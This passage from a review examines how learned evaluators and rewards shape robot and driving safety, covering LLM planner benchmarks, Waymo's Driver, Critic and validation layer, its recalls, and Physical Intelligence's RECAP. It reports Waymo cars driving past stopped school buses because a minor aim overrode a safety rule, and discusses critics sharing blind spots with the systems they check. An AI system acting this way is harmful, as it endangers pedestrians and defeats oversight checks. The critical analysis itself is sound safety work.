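Safe examples helped every model in the table. Guidelines helped the commercial models about as much, and Gemini 3 Pro more, but did little for the open models. Turning a rule such as "keep metal out of microwaves" into the right extra step seems harder than copying the pattern of a plan that already includes that step. Examples are therefore the better choice for a small planner running on a robot's own computer.

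When GPT-5-mini reviewed its own plans, the share without hazards rose from 61 to 70 per cent, but the share that completed the task fell from 80 to 61 per cent. As a result, fewer tasks ended both safely and successfully.

These gains required no training and no reward model. Researchers who report that a reward has made a planner safer should therefore also test the original planner with two good examples in its prompt. However, the examples and guidelines in CAPSafe closely matched its hazards, so they would probably help less in a home with different hazards.

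The newest models in these three studies date from late 2025, and later ones may do considerably better. SLoSa's tests included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, whose plans almost never broke a safety constraint. But its prompts stated the constraints, so the results don't show whether these models would recognize dangers on their own, as DESPITE, SafetyALFRED and CAPSafe require.

### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

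Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-known vehicles that learn from an automatic evaluator. It outlined its approach in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. The Driver plans the vehicle's movements, the Simulator creates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts all three from one large model, then trains smaller versions that are fast enough for everyday use.

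A vision-language component, trained using Google's Gemini, helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the component can signal that the car should take another route even if the lane is physically clear. It supplies information to a separate decoder, which generates the trajectory. The component is therefore less directly tied to the trajectory than the language model in DriveMA, which writes both the meta-action and the path.

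The company describes two ways the Driver learns. In the Simulator, reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the Driver for its actions. On the road, the Critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the Critic checks in simulation that the problem is gone. The Critic thus works at the execution level. On a real car, a separate onboard validation layer checks a planned trajectory before it takes effect.

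Waymo gave more detail about the Critic in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). It wrote that without a good Critic, the Driver "risks grading its own homework". The Critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It examines millions of miles of real driving a week and tens of billions in simulation.

The same risk applies to the Driver and Critic. They come from the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots, just as two reward models both gave high scores to a robot opening the wrong drawer. Training each for its own job may reduce the overlap, but neither post reports how much remains.

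The validation layer is meant to catch the Driver's errors. According to the August post, it is also an AI system and checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. These checks help only if the system perceives the situation correctly and has a rule for it.

These claims come from Waymo, which has reasons to present itself well. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) linked the company's December post to an effort to build trust after its cars had killed pets. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software said that systems with a single network from sensors to steering had not met the company's safety standard. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

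### What crash rates can and cannot show

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe overall is fairly strong. Waymo reports that, in the cities where it operates, they have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that analyses by two outside publications, *Ars Technica* and *Understanding AI*, support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's slides in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) give reductions of 82 to 92 per cent for three overlapping types of crash over more than 170 million miles.

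None of these figures isolates the effect of the reward. A crash rate also depends on the sensors, the maps, the Driver, the validation layer and the choice of roads. A new release could crash less because of better feedback from the Critic or because of better radar. A good validation layer might also hide a bad reward, since the crash rate could stay the same if the Driver proposed worse trajectories and the layer blocked them. The number of trajectories that the layer rejects per mile would reveal this, but neither post gives it.

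Waymo (2025) describes how it decides that a release is ready, and says that it compares predictions made before deployment with later performance on the road. This is a sensible check of the whole system, but it has the same limitation.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just passed in front of it was still crossing the road.

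Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The company had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. According to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and "that it should proceed". The minor aim of keeping out of the way had therefore overridden a safety rule.

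Waymo attributed this to a design feature and didn't mention a reward, so the fault may have nothing to do with how the Driver was trained, although it looks like the trade-off in a weighted reward where a small bonus outweighs a violation. None of these violations caused an injury, so the incidents show that a fleet can have a very good crash record and still break an important rule.

The Austin school bus incidents also show why outside evidence matters after a fix. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November 2025 had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus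 safety violations*. Both statements can be true, because later updates may have solved the problem. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, has also been examining the Austin incidents.

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which one drove onto a closed freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Neither the Critic nor the validation layer prevented these failures, and the recall notices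 don't show whether either detected them.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has published much more about how it uses a learned score. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that trains a vision-language-action model on its own attempts at a task as well as on human demonstrations. During some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake. Each attempt gets a label for its outcome.

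From these labels, the researchers train a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain before success. They divide the estimate by the maximum length of the task and give it a minus sign, so 0 means success and lower values mean that more work remains. The advantage of an action is

reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

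Suppose the maximum length is 100 steps, each step has a reward of −0.01, and the robot has an estimated 40 steps to go, so the value is −0.40. If the estimate falls to 25 after the robot takes 10 steps, the advantage is −0.10 − 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.05, because the robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10. If the robot instead drops something during those 10 steps and the estimate rises to 60, the advantage is −0.10 − 0.60 + 0.40 = −0.30.

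The policy then trains on all the attempts by imitation, with one addition. Each action carries a label for whether its advantage was high or low, so the model learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot works, its input includes the "high" label. The general form of the improved policy is

π(action) ∝ π₀(action) · (π₀(action | high) / π₀(action))^β

Here a larger β favours good actions more strongly, the opposite of its effect in the KL penalty. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the probability of the action given the "high" label. According to *ExToken* (2026), a robot can learn from poor attempts this way, and engineers can repeat the process as new experience arrives.

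On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These results are some of the best evidence that a learned score can make robots faster and more reliable outside a simulator.

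The company reported these figures for the full method, including the human corrections, so they don't measure the value function's contribution alone. They also don't measure safety. A value function that predicts time to success isn't trained to penalize a robot for splashing hot milk if it still finishes the drink, unless the person labelling the outcome counts that as a failure. The trained model controls a robot's movements, so the result doesn't show that the same method would improve a written plan.

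### What developers do not publish

Waymo's two posts mention rewards and penalties but give no weights. With the weights, outsiders could repeat Knox and colleagues' calculation of how much crash risk a reward allows, and check whether any bonus outweighs a traffic rule. The published reports on the language models in DESPITE describe safety training only in broad categories.

The posts don't give the Critic's error rates either. A single average could hide a weakness, as it did with Robometer and the wrong drawer, so it would be more useful to have the rates of misses and false alarms for each type of dangerous event. Even Physical Intelligence's much fuller account illustrates its value function with selected runs, including a failed one where the estimate drops when the robot makes mistakes. These examples show that the function can detect mistakes, but not how often it misses them.

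Waymo's posts also don't describe a case in which the Critic was wrong, though the school bus violations would be a good test. The Austin district recorded 19 of them independently, so Waymo could report how many the Critic had flagged before the district complained. If the Critic had flagged most of them, Waymo was slow to act on its warnings, and if it had flagged few, it was missing the same errors that the Driver was making.
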